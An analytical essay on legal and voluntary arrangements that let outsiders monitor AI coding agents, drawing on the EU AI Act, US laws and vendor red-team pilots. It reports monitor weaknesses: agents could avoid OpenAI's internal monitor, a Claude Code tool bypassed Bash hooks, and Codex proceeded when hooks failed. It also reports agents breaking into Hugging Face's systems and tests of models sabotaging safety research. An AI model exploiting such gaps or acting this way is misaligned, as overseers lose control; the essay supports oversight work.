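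Under the act, a high-risk system must automatically record events while it runs. The vendor and the operator must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the vendor's instructions must explain how the operator can collect and interpret them. A regulator can demand the vendor's logs if it gives its reasons. An operator could share its own logs with an outside monitor, within the limits of privacy law, but if the agent runs in the vendor's cloud, the vendor may control most of the logs. The act doesn't require logs to arrive while the agent is still working, so a monitor relying on them might not learn that the agent had deleted a database until hours later.

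The duty of human oversight comes closer to live monitoring. The vendor must design a high-risk system so that people can follow what it does, override its output, stop it, and stay aware that people tend to trust machines too much. The vendor can build these measures into the system or tell the operator which ones to put in place. It could therefore comply by supplying its own dashboard and stop button, without giving another company's software access to any tool calls. Operators must monitor the system according to the vendor's instructions, but vendors do not have to support the operator's preferred monitor.

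Many coding agents may fall entirely outside these duties, because writing software is not one of the listed areas. Under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its vendor excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, from the instructions to the terms of service. A vendor can therefore keep its product out of the category by restricting it consistently, but a bare disclaimer isn't enough if the same materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

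The act does give a right to technical access to one kind of company, a business that adapts an agent for a high-risk purpose. That business takes over the vendor's legal duties, and the original vendor has to help it comply. Under the 2026 amendments, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, this help includes documentation, a list of known failure modes, and "targeted technical access" for testing and validation. But the vendor owes none of it if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use, so a vendor can probably avoid giving access by adding one clause to its terms.

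### The Commission's power to evaluate models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include the models behind coding agents. Since August 2026, the Commission can evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may do this when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Article 92 lets it demand access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission must give reasons for the demand and set a deadline. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

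This is the strongest right of access in any of these instruments because the company can't decline. But only the Commission and its experts can use it, for a particular evaluation, and it covers the model, not necessarily the harness. An evaluation of the model alone would not have revealed that Claude Code's new Monitor tool bypassed hooks written for Bash. When one company makes both the agent and the model, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, the Commission's AI Office also supervises the whole system, but it has few duties to enforce there unless the system is high-risk.

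A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how makers of the most capable models can meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. Companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the act. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators assess these models, unless a model is as safe as one the company has already assessed or the company searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. After release, they agree to give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish what they find.

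This promise is valuable to researchers who otherwise see only summaries of a model's reasoning. However, the companies choose the evaluators by their own published criteria, and no company has to sign the Code. Meta declined to sign when it appeared in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act, but it can propose another way to comply.

### What overseers may not know

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the people the act expects to oversee agents will often lack the information they need. A model's maker knows the most about how it behaves but can't foresee all the tools and settings it will be used with. The operator knows the setting but depends on the maker to explain the model's limits. The act tries to close this gap by requiring companies to disclose information to one another, but this works poorly when responsibility for an agent is spread over many companies.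 Regulators check only occasionally, and Gardhouse and colleagues think they lack suitable tools for overseeing an agent's actions or intervening in them.

The paper illustrates the difficulty with an experiment in which Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for a month. Claude lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked, but no single decision explained the failure. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and better oversight, and results in its own offices improved substantially. But at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. An inspector who had seen only the second trial in Anthropic's offices would have been too optimistic about the system.

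The argument rests on legal analysis and a few examples, so it doesn't show how often overseers will lack information. The argument applies least to operators that run agents on their own machines and monitor them through hooks. It is more persuasive for regulators, researchers who work from donated logs, and operators whose agents run in the vendor's cloud.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a report that includes how far outside evaluators took part in assessing it. The law does not require companies to invite outside evaluators.

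State officials receive more than the public does. A company must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and their accounts may sometimes reveal more than a formal report would. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

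New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires safety frameworks and incident reports, and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. For coding agents, the shorter deadline could help a regulator secure logs before anyone deletes them, but the company still writes the report. Neither state's law gives researchers or operators a right to test a model, read an agent's logs or connect anything to a harness.

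According to Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audited company has to show its auditor enough to reach a conclusion, but the audit requirement gives nobody else access. Annual audits are also infrequent for a product that changes quickly. At the pace of Claude Code's updates in autumn 2026, a product would be updated on more than 200 days between one audit and the next. An auditor could still learn whether a company tests its hooks before each release, which would be more useful than testing one version of them.

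### Federal standards and the White House accord

The United States has no federal equivalent of these laws. In February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency NIST, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) lists the initiative's subjects as identity, authorisation, monitoring and interoperability. NIST's standards are voluntary, so the initiative can't by itself give anyone a right of access. Kovrr found that agents' logs are hard to compare, so the initiative could still help if large customers insisted on a common format.

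The initiative's political position has become less settled. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name, were reporting informally to a White House office. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department and is supposed to be independent. Outside overseers would have less reason to trust its advice on monitoring if political staff could shape it.

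On 29 September 2026 the White House published a voluntary accord on AI safety signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. The companies agreed to stronger internal controls, independent audits and a board committee to review their progress. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, and Congress was at an impasse.

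The accord at first had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by the end of January. Auditors could therefore start a year before the Illinois law requires them. But they have no deadline to finish, and a company could hire an auditor on time and then show it very little.

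### METR's visits to OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies have voluntarily given some outsiders far more access than the law requires. Two safety non-profits, METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes access to OpenAI's code, internal documents and the monitor's prompts, and interviews with about a dozen staff. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the researchers had an escort and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

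The evaluators estimated that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, and found several ways an agent could avoid the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes.

OpenAI had considerable control over what the public learned. The full 61-page report went only to the company's researchers and security staff. METR published an account on 22 October, but OpenAI redacted the details of one flaw. Redacting such details is sensible because they could help someone evade a monitor, but readers then have to trust the evaluators' judgement of how serious the flaw is. The account also described the system as it was three months earlier, and the exercise left out changes that OpenAI was already making.

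METR had done similar work at Anthropic earlier in the year. According to METR (2026), one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, with substantial access to its systems and with staff available to answer questions. The exercise revealed several new weaknesses, but none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further in October 2026 and gave METR's researchers employee-level access.

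The company also decides how long an investigator can stay. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, two METR staff and a Redwood researcher went to OpenAI to study how the agents had behaved. They had planned to stay two days, but the data was too limited, and OpenAI invited them back twice. They spent six days there in total, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigation would have been weaker if OpenAI had held them to two days. The report states that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

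This kind of access also depends on which companies volunteer. METR's *Updates* lists eight reviews and tests between March and November 2026 that examined a company's unreleased models, internal systems or risk reports. All eight concern Anthropic or OpenAI. METR has also published on the wider industry, but its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* draws partly on models and information that the participating companies chose to share.

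### Apollo's test of auto mode and the embedded pilots

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot test of Claude Code's auto mode. Apollo inserted failures of varying severity into real coding sessions, ran existing benchmarks, and staged attacks that changed during the test. Apollo found areas that needed improvement, and Anthropic carried out its recommendations. The short published account doesn't state how long the test lasted, what access Apollo had, or whether Anthropic could edit the text. It also gives no detection rates, so readers can't tell how well auto mode performed.

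Apollo wants to repeat such tests whenever a developer releases a new version of its monitor or the risk from its models grows. This would suit frequently changing software better than a yearly audit, but the developer would still have to invite Apollo each time.

OpenAI has published more about the terms of its next evaluations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions:

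- OpenAI approves the staff who take part, and decides on any request for further access.
- Transluce can see the full reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.
- It may not publish results about internal-only models.
- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, but Transluce otherwise controls its report and may say if the restrictions affected its conclusions.
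- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, apart from the computing and facilities it needs on site, and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. The reporting is the best protection in the agreement because, although OpenAI can still refuse requests, it gives OpenAI a reason not to.

Apollo's four-month pilot has similar terms, and they also cover what OpenAI's staff tell Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish this information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence behind a finding.

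Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access in September. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The four organisations also differ in how independent their roles are. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. This work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders will learn less from it.

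### Testing by government institutes

A government institute doesn't automatically get better access than a non-profit. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) relies on agreements with the companies, and the terms vary. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants. The institute could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models, one of them unreleased at the time, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, so a comparison between the companies rests on less evidence for OpenAI. With Anthropic's cooperation, UK AISI has also tested successive versions of an internal monitor that reviews coding agents' actions before they run, and found weaknesses in every version.

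### Whether anyone may attach a live monitor

The table compares what each instrument gives an outsider as of early December 2026.

| Instrument | Who gets access | To what | When and for how long | Can the vendor change or end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Operators and regulators | Logs and tools for human oversight | From December 2027 or August 2028; at least six months of logs | No, but it designs the tools |
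| AI Act, adapted systems | A company that makes an agent high-risk | Documentation and technical access for testing | When it takes over the legal duties; no fixed length | It can rule out such uses in advance |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission and its experts | The model, including source code | Since August 2026, for a particular evaluation | No |
| EU Code of Practice | External evaluators | The most capable models | Before and after release | Yes, signing is voluntary |
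| California and New York laws | The public and state officials | Frameworks and reports | Since January 2026 in California; from January 2027 in New York | No, but it writes them |
| Illinois law | An independent auditor | What the audit requires | Every year from 2028 | It cannot skip the audit |
| Federal standards initiative | Nobody | Nothing | Begun in February 2026 | It can ignore the standards |
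| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | What the company agrees to show | Hired by the end of 2026; no end date | Yes |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Two researchers | Code, documents, monitor prompts and staff | Three weeks | Yes |
| Apollo's test of auto mode | Apollo | Auto mode | Length not published | Yes |
| OpenAI's embedded pilots | Four organisations | Selected models, tests and records | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | OpenAI decides on further access |
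| UK institute's testing | Government researchers | Models and some internal monitors | By agreement | Yes |

The voluntary arrangements mostly cover models before release and agents that the vendor uses itself. They let evaluators closely examine what no operator can see, but they don't let anyone watch an agent work for a customer. The laws cover products on the market, but mainly through documents, tests and records. They resemble Article 40 of the Digital Services Act in this respect.

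The AI Act's duty of human oversight comes closest to an exception, because it requires that someone be able to watch a high-risk system and stop it. The wording leaves room for the argument that an operator of hundreds of agents can meet this duty only with software, and that the vendor must therefore let such software connect. A court or regulator might one day accept that argument. But the wording doesn't entitle the operator to choose whose software to use, and the duty won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

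A vendor that removed all its hooks would probably break none of these laws, although it might break a contract with a customer. California's law requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, so a promise there to keep hooks working could become enforceable. But the developer may change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

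## Does this record apply to AI agents?

Since a vendor could probably remove its hooks without breaking any AI law, outside overseers have to judge how likely it is to do so, or to narrow the hooks until they are of little use. The history of other industries gives them reason to worry. The argument has five premises:

1. Vendors can change the interfaces that outside monitors use.
2. Vendors will sometimes gain by narrowing those interfaces.
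3. Companies in that position have often narrowed access when nothing bound them.
4. Binding duties have reduced this.
5. AI agents are similar enough to those companies' products for the same to happen again.

Outside oversight of AI agents will therefore last only if binding duties protect it or it relies on interception points the vendor does not control.

An argument from precedent can make this conclusion probable but not certain. The word "only" also goes further than the premises do, because evidence that duties have helped doesn't show that nothing else would. The main alternative is pressure from customers. (An enforceable contract counts here as a binding duty.)

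### What vendors control and what they gain

Vendors control their hooks, but many agents run on the operator's own machine, where the operator can postpone an update or install a sensor in the kernel. Some harnesses are also open source, so an operator can maintain its own copy. Researchers could do nothing comparable with the data on Facebook's servers.

Most of these agents still need a model that runs on the vendor's servers. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* explains that OpenCode identified itself to Anthropic's servers as Anthropic's own command-line program, which let people use it with a flat-rate subscription. Anthropic was able to block this in January 2026 even though OpenCode ran on the customers' machines, but customers lost only the flat-rate price. A vendor could refuse to serve old versions of its own harness in the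 same way, and an operator that postpones updates also misses security fixes.

It is less obvious that vendors gain by narrowing hooks, since companies are more willing to buy an agent they can control. Vendors have better reasons to protect their models than to narrow hooks. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), AI companies are reluctant to give auditors access to models, and outsiders can use even an ordinary API to extract training data, train a rival model on the answers or get around safeguards. A hook exposes vendors to very little of this risk.

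But a vendor can narrow an interface without wanting to hide anything. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) discusses faults in the data that social media companies gave researchers. It finds no indication that the faults were intentional, but argues that the companies' lack of incentive to share data correctly still undermined the research. Similarly, a vendor saves engineers' time by not checking every new tool against customers' old hook filters. The second premise is therefore easier to defend if it includes savings from neglect as well as gains from concealment.

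### Customers who can leave

Hooks serve paying customers, who can change supplier. The academics who lost access to Twitter's data had no such power, and companies that could pay fared much better. Tech Policy Press' *Why Commercial Tools Can Scrape Social Media But Researchers Can't* counts more than 250 commercial tools for monitoring social media. One provider, Meltwater, reported revenue of $439 million in 2022 from more than 27,000 clients, an average of about $16,000 each. If an operator is more like one of Meltwater's clients than like an academic, the social media record overstates its risk of losing access.

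Some evidence suggests that business customers also make AI companies more open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates developers on what they disclose, found that companies focused on selling to businesses scored above average. But companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice also scored above average, and the index rates disclosures about models, not the quality of hooks.

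In May 2026 Anthropic partly reversed its policy on outside harnesses. *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (Axios, 2026) reports that subscribers would get a monthly credit to spend on tools such as OpenClaw. Many subscribers were angry that the credit was separate from their normal allowance, and some said they were switching to Codex. OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor that works with Claude, told its users that the credit would also cover some uses of Anthropic's own software, including `claude -p`, which runs Claude Code from a script.

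Customers could switch to other vendors, and Anthropic restored some of what it had taken away, but on terms it set itself. Axios expects every vendor to move away from unlimited use eventually because they all face the same costs. Switching doesn't help customers avoid a restriction if every vendor has the same reason to impose it.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) also argues that AI companies disclose less about their data and model designs as more rivals enter the market, although some publish these details and win users who want to evaluate a model. Competition probably encourages vendors to show what customers can judge, such as most hook events, and to hide what rivals can copy, such as a model's full reasoning.

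Switching may become harder, too. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, argue that AI companies are moving from supplying models to selling the products built on them, which raises the risk of locking customers in. An operator that has written hooks, permission rules and scripts for one agent would have to rewrite many of them for another. Businesses paid for Windows as well, but in 2006 security companies got the interfaces they wanted only after the European Commission raised concerns.

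The greatest limit on customers' power is that they can object only to losses they notice. If a vendor removed its hooks altogether, its largest customers would complain within hours, but the gap between Claude Code's Monitor tool and hooks written for Bash lasted more than six months. Customers' leverage is therefore good protection against a vendor withdrawing its hooks, but much weaker protection against a vendor narrowing what they cover.

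### A record made of withdrawals

Journalists and researchers write about an interface when a company closes it but rarely about one that has worked for ten years, so a history based on published accounts will contain too many withdrawals. Suppose companies withdraw 20 out of 100 interfaces, and writers cover 80% of the withdrawals but only 5% of the survivors. The published record would then contain 16 withdrawals and four survivors, and a reader would estimate the withdrawal rate at 80% instead of 20%.

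Measuring the true rate would require listing interfaces when they launch and following all of them for years, and no such count seems to exist. NetLab UFRJ's index of 15 platforms is a little better than individual case histories because it includes companies that kept their interfaces open, such as YouTube, but it rates current access, not how much companies have taken away. *Coevolution of Platform Dominance and Governance Strategies* followed four leading platforms over several years and found that their owners changed how they governed outside producers as the platforms became more dominant. This suggests that a vendor's generosity while it is still competing for customers is a poor guide to its later behaviour. Because the study covers only market leaders, it can't show how ordinary platforms behave.

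The bias affects estimates of how often companies narrow access more than it affects the evidence about why they do it. X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate shows a company retaliating against critics, regardless of how many other companies did not. The record also undercounts narrowing, because companies that narrow access quietly get as little attention as those that keep it stable. Facebook left half its American users out of a dataset for more than a year before anyone noticed.

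The argument also holds if the yearly risk is low. If an interface has a 5% chance of being seriously narrowed in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such narrowing in ten years is about 40%. An operator that expects to rely on agents for a decade should plan for that. The record supports the claim that companies have repeatedly narrowed access for recurring reasons, but it does not establish that most companies do so.

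### Duties that came late or worked badly

The evidence on whether binding duties help is mixed. American banking rules had not taken effect two years after regulators finished them, and by mid-September 2026 no researcher had received internal data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. *Post-Post-API Age* points out that companies still decide who gets access even to public data, and Bekavac and Mayer doubt that this access is usable in practice for independent scrutiny.

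Some duties worked much better. European carmakers may not add their own conditions to garages' access, and British banks must meet a published limit on downtime. Outsiders can check compliance with both rules without trusting the company's account. The researchers' right to data depends far more on judgement, including whether a project is necessary and whether the data is available elsewhere. This difference probably matters more than the severity of the penalties, because access was still slow even though the Commission can impose very large fines under the Digital Services Act.

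Even in banking, the law may explain only part of the success, since JPMorgan Chase's customers kept their apps without a binding rule. The evidence supports the fourth premise well for specific duties that outsiders can check, but poorly for a general right to request data.

A duty could also discourage vendors from offering new hooks. Most of Claude Code's 33 hook events appeared within about a year, though no law required them. If Anthropic had to support every new event permanently, it would have a reason to add fewer.

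### Published comparisons with social media

Several authors have compared access to AI with access to platform data. They write mainly about chatbots and models, so their arguments apply more directly to researchers than to operators.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, warn that AI companies could repeat social media companies' restrictions on researchers, and argue that AI companies have even more control. A chatbot's answers are private, unlike most posts, and using a leading model usually requires an account. If a company suspends a researcher's account, the research stops. Some researchers had already lost accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. The paper's broader account of researchers' fears is based on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common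 it is.

*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) is mainly about companies' incentives. Metaxa and Engler conclude from two decades of social media that researchers can't rely on companies to provide data, and that AI companies face many of the same pressures, including the risk that data will lead to public criticism. Their system, AI Watchman, sends models the same questions about hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication, it recorded GPT-5 refusing more questions about abortion, then returning to its earlier rate a week later. Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that this doesn't reveal the cause. But nobody could have discovered the change afterwards, because researchers can't query a model as it was last month.

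AI companies may also come to earn money from advertising, as social media companies do. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe a few weeks before the EU designated it, and will have to publish an archive of the advertisements. A company that depends on advertisers has more to fear from a critical report, as X's lawsuits showed. This concern applies much less to coding agents, which customers pay for directly.

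AI developers already seem to be disclosing less. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) cites an average fall of 17 points in their scores on Stanford's 100-indicator transparency index between 2024 and 2025. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the 2025 index, which added new indicators and rated several companies for the first time.

Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, draw lessons from social media but note that people who talk to a chatbot expect privacy and may reveal personal or commercial secrets. A company therefore has a stronger reason to withhold conversations than Facebook had to withhold public posts. Testing a model usually involves little personal data, so privacy is a weaker reason for refusing to let researchers test a model than for refusing to share users' chats.

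In a white paper, ICLE, a law and economics research centre, questions the assumption that AI markets will develop as earlier digital markets did. It warns that intervening too early can distort competition, just as intervening too late can entrench a dominant company. The warning is fair, since researchers studying Facebook had no close substitute for it, whereas an operator can choose among several coding agents. If that remains true, customers will keep some of their leverage.

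ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, argues that regulating AI to avoid social media's mistakes may produce different mistakes. It points out that policymakers still can't agree on how to regulate social media, so they could hardly have done so 20 years ago, when they knew less. This argument is persuasive for liability rules and age checks, ITIF's main examples, but less so for researcher access, which could provide some of the knowledge policymakers lack. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) also considers the danger of untested rules, but lists the lack of independent safety testing as an obstacle to understanding the harm chatbots do.

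For an outside monitor that competes with the vendor's own, Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* offers better comparisons than social media. It describes how Amazon and Google favoured their own services, and how the law made railways and telephone companies serve everyone on equal terms. It proposes barring model providers from cutting off or slowing down customers that compete with them. The security companies that depended on Windows were in much the same position as Apollo Research is now. Microsoft never stopped supporting outside security products, so this comparison gives more reason to worry about unequal treatment than to expect hooks to disappear.

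### Two thought experiments

Suppose a vendor guarantees by contract that its hooks will never change. A bank runs the vendor's coding agent on its developers' laptops, with one monitor attached to the hooks and another in the kernel. The vendor then releases a cheaper, faster version that runs in its own cloud, and within a year every developer has moved to it. The same hook events still fire with the same fields, so the vendor has kept its promise.

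The bank can still block commands, but it has lost the kernel record. If the cloud version gains a tool that fires no hook, the bank has no second source that would reveal it. A count of narrowed interfaces would not include this case, because nobody withdrew anything and the bank chose to move. A duty to leave hooks unchanged would not help. The bank would need its own machines in the cloud arrangement, or a duty on the vendor to provide records that someone else can verify.

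Public descriptions of agents rarely cover this kind of independence. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 papers, manuals and other public documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records for monitoring, but only four clearly showed that whatever checked the agent's work was independent of the agent. The selected documents were rich in technical detail, and a system may have controls that its documents don't mention. Still, a bank choosing an agent would have trouble learning from such documents whether the checks on it were independent.

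A company that runs an open-source harness on its own servers can put a check before every tool call, and no vendor can remove it. Suppose the company's model comes from a vendor that returns only a brief summary of its reasoning, and the agent copies a folder of customer records to a second location. The monitor receives the full command and can block it, but the command is the same whether the agent is making a sensible backup before a risky change or has misunderstood the task. The full reasoning might show which. If the vendor later shortens its summaries, the monitor will have even less information, although nothing in the harness has changed.

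The company controls every interception point but still depends on the vendor for access to the model's reasoning. It could switch to an open model and read the reasoning itself, though the quality might be lower. It could also ask lawmakers to require vendors to disclose reasoning, but vendors would have much stronger grounds to object to this than to a duty about hooks, because competitors could train on the disclosed reasoning. It is also hard to tell how much the company loses without this access, since a model's written reasoning can leave out what actually led to an action.

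These cases show that many overseers will need both a duty on the vendor and an interception point of their own, not one or the other as the conclusion says. An operator can lose its independent record even when the vendor meets a duty about its hooks, and an operator that owns every interception point can still lose information that only the vendor has. The duty will also have to cover more than the stability of one interface.

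### How the argument fares for each overseer

For an operator's monitor, the argument is strongest about narrowing and weakest about withdrawal. The operator pays the vendor, can threaten to leave, and can install its own sensors on machines it runs, all without a new law. A large bank may also be able to negotiate a contract that requires notice of changes. A company with 20 developers probably can't, and it is also less likely to have an engineer who notices a missing event. The argument therefore applies more strongly to the smaller company, especially once its agents run in the vendor's cloud.

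The conclusion is strongest for public-interest researchers. They pay little or nothing, their findings can embarrass the company, and outsiders lost most in the precedents closest to their situation. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* adds that researchers who fear losing API access may hesitate to publish work based on scraped data, so a company can influence research without cutting off access. The public relies heavily on AI companies' own reports for information on how people use AI. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the researcher Anka Reuel as saying that no independent source can corroborate those reports. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which collects and analyses real conversations to provide such a source.

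Such collections can partly substitute for a duty to provide access. Harrington and Vermeulen note that data gathered independently of social media companies proved more accurate than data from the companies' research interfaces. This approach suits coding agents fairly well because users can donate their logs, but volunteers are not typical users, and the reasoning in those logs may be encrypted. Researchers therefore most need a legal right of access, even though the right Europe gave them to platforms' internal data has produced the poorest results so far.

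Regulators with legal powers already rely on binding duties, not on a hook or a vendor's goodwill, so for them the first half of the conclusion is close to a truism. A government body without such powers is in a position more like a researcher's. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had been unable to test some models before release, although the developers had promised to allow it. The institute has since tested unreleased models, but still by agreement.

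A regulator can compel a company to hand over its records, but those records won't include an action that the company's software never reported. For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent to the road tests that exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating is a record from the operator's own machines, if the operator kept one.

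## Arrangements that could make outside oversight last

An operator that wants its monitor to keep working for years can get promises from the vendor or rely on software and measurements that the vendor can't change. Six arrangements protect against different kinds of reduction in the monitor's coverage, and most work only if somebody notices the reduction.

| Arrangement | What it protects against | Who enforces it | Main cost | How it can fail |
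|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and procurement terms | Removed events, changed fields, new tools that hooks miss | The customer, in court or by leaving | Negotiation, and perhaps a higher price | Small customers can't get the terms |
| Shared technical standard | Incompatible formats and tool names | Nobody, unless a contract or law refers to it | Years of committee work | Vendors ignore it or adopt only the easiest part |
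| Statutory notice and parity | Sudden changes and better access for the vendor's own monitor | A regulator and the courts | Slow lawmaking and compliance work | Vague wording and late enforcement |
| Fallback access | Loss of oversight while the hook is broken | The customer, if the vendor has agreed to it | A second route to maintain | Nobody keeps the second route ready |
| Open-source harness | Removal of hooks | The operator itself | Maintenance, and possibly weaker results | The model's vendor raises the price or reveals less reasoning |
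| Measurement outside the vendor's software | Gaps that nobody notices | Whoever runs the machine | Specialist staff | The agents move to the vendor's cloud |

### What AARM asks of a vendor

Errico's AARM specification lists what a vendor should provide when its agent runs in the vendor's own cloud. The main requirement is a hook that runs before every action with side effects, such as changing a file, writing to a database or sending a message. The agent has to wait for the monitor's decision before starting the action.

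The vendor also has to carry out any of five answers from the monitor: allow, deny, change the action, ask a person, or hold the action until more information arrives. It must tell the monitor at least the tool, the operation, its parameters, the user and the session, let the customer export a record of each decision, and offer a fail-closed setting. Claude Code's `PreToolUse` hook already does much of this. Errico argues that a vendor that lets customers add tools to an agent should also let them add controls, since both need the same kind of connection. Phone makers already let employers install profiles that restrict what a work phone can do.

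Even a vendor that accepts the whole list keeps control of the result. Errico writes that resistance to bypass "depends entirely on vendor implementation", because the monitor can judge only the actions that the vendor's code sends to it. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, makes this dependence precise. He proves that a monitor prevents every forbidden effect if four conditions hold:

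1. Every effect passes through a point where the monitor can hold it.
2. The system checks and carries out actions one at a time, so the monitor judges the situation that the action will actually meet.
3. The monitor rejects every action that would break the rule.
4. A rejection stops the action, and so does a failure of the monitor.

The proof is that no forbidden effect exists at the start, and under these conditions no action can add one. Meeting the conditions is harder, and only the third depends mainly on the monitor. The vendor affects the first whenever it adds a tool, the second if it runs several subagents at once, and the fourth through the hook's failure settings. In April, Vaughan (2026) reported in *Codex CLI Hooks* that Codex let a call proceed if the hook crashed, timed out or returned an invalid answer.

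AARM's certification procedure so far tests monitors, not vendors. AARM's *Conformance Requirements* tell a product's maker to run it with real agents, compile evidence for each requirement, and submit it for a report within 14 days. Products in AARM's registry include firewalls and access controls for agents. In one of the specification's tests, the tester sets a rule against an action, requests that action, and checks that it doesn't run and that the attempt is recorded. A monitor attached to Claude Code's Bash hook could have passed this test last summer and still missed every command sent through the Monitor tool. Errico lists certification of vendors' hooks as future work, which would probably do more good than certifying another monitor.

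### Shared formats and tool names

Vendors' hooks have become similar without any agreement to standardize them. *The Agent Hook Convergence* (Vaughan, 2026) compares five coding agents and finds nearly the same basic design in each. The details still differ. Checkmarx's *ast-cx-hooks* library translates a single rule about shell commands into the formats of seven agents, including two versions of GitHub's Copilot with incompatible hooks.

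A translator can't supply an event that an agent never sends. *Introducing AARTS* (Křoustek, 2026) describes a monitor from the security company Gen that looks for agents installing malicious software packages. One agent reported the package and its details, another reported only the text of the command, and a third reported nothing.

Gen responded with a draft standard for what agents should report to any monitor. *AARTS* (2026) sorts tools into categories, so that Cursor's "terminal" and Claude Code's Bash both count as `shell`. A rule about the category would have prevented the Monitor gap by covering the new tool from its first day, if someone had categorized it correctly. Monitor's network-listening mode would have needed a different category, so the mapping takes some judgement. Gen calls a test suite for these mappings a priority but released the draft without one.

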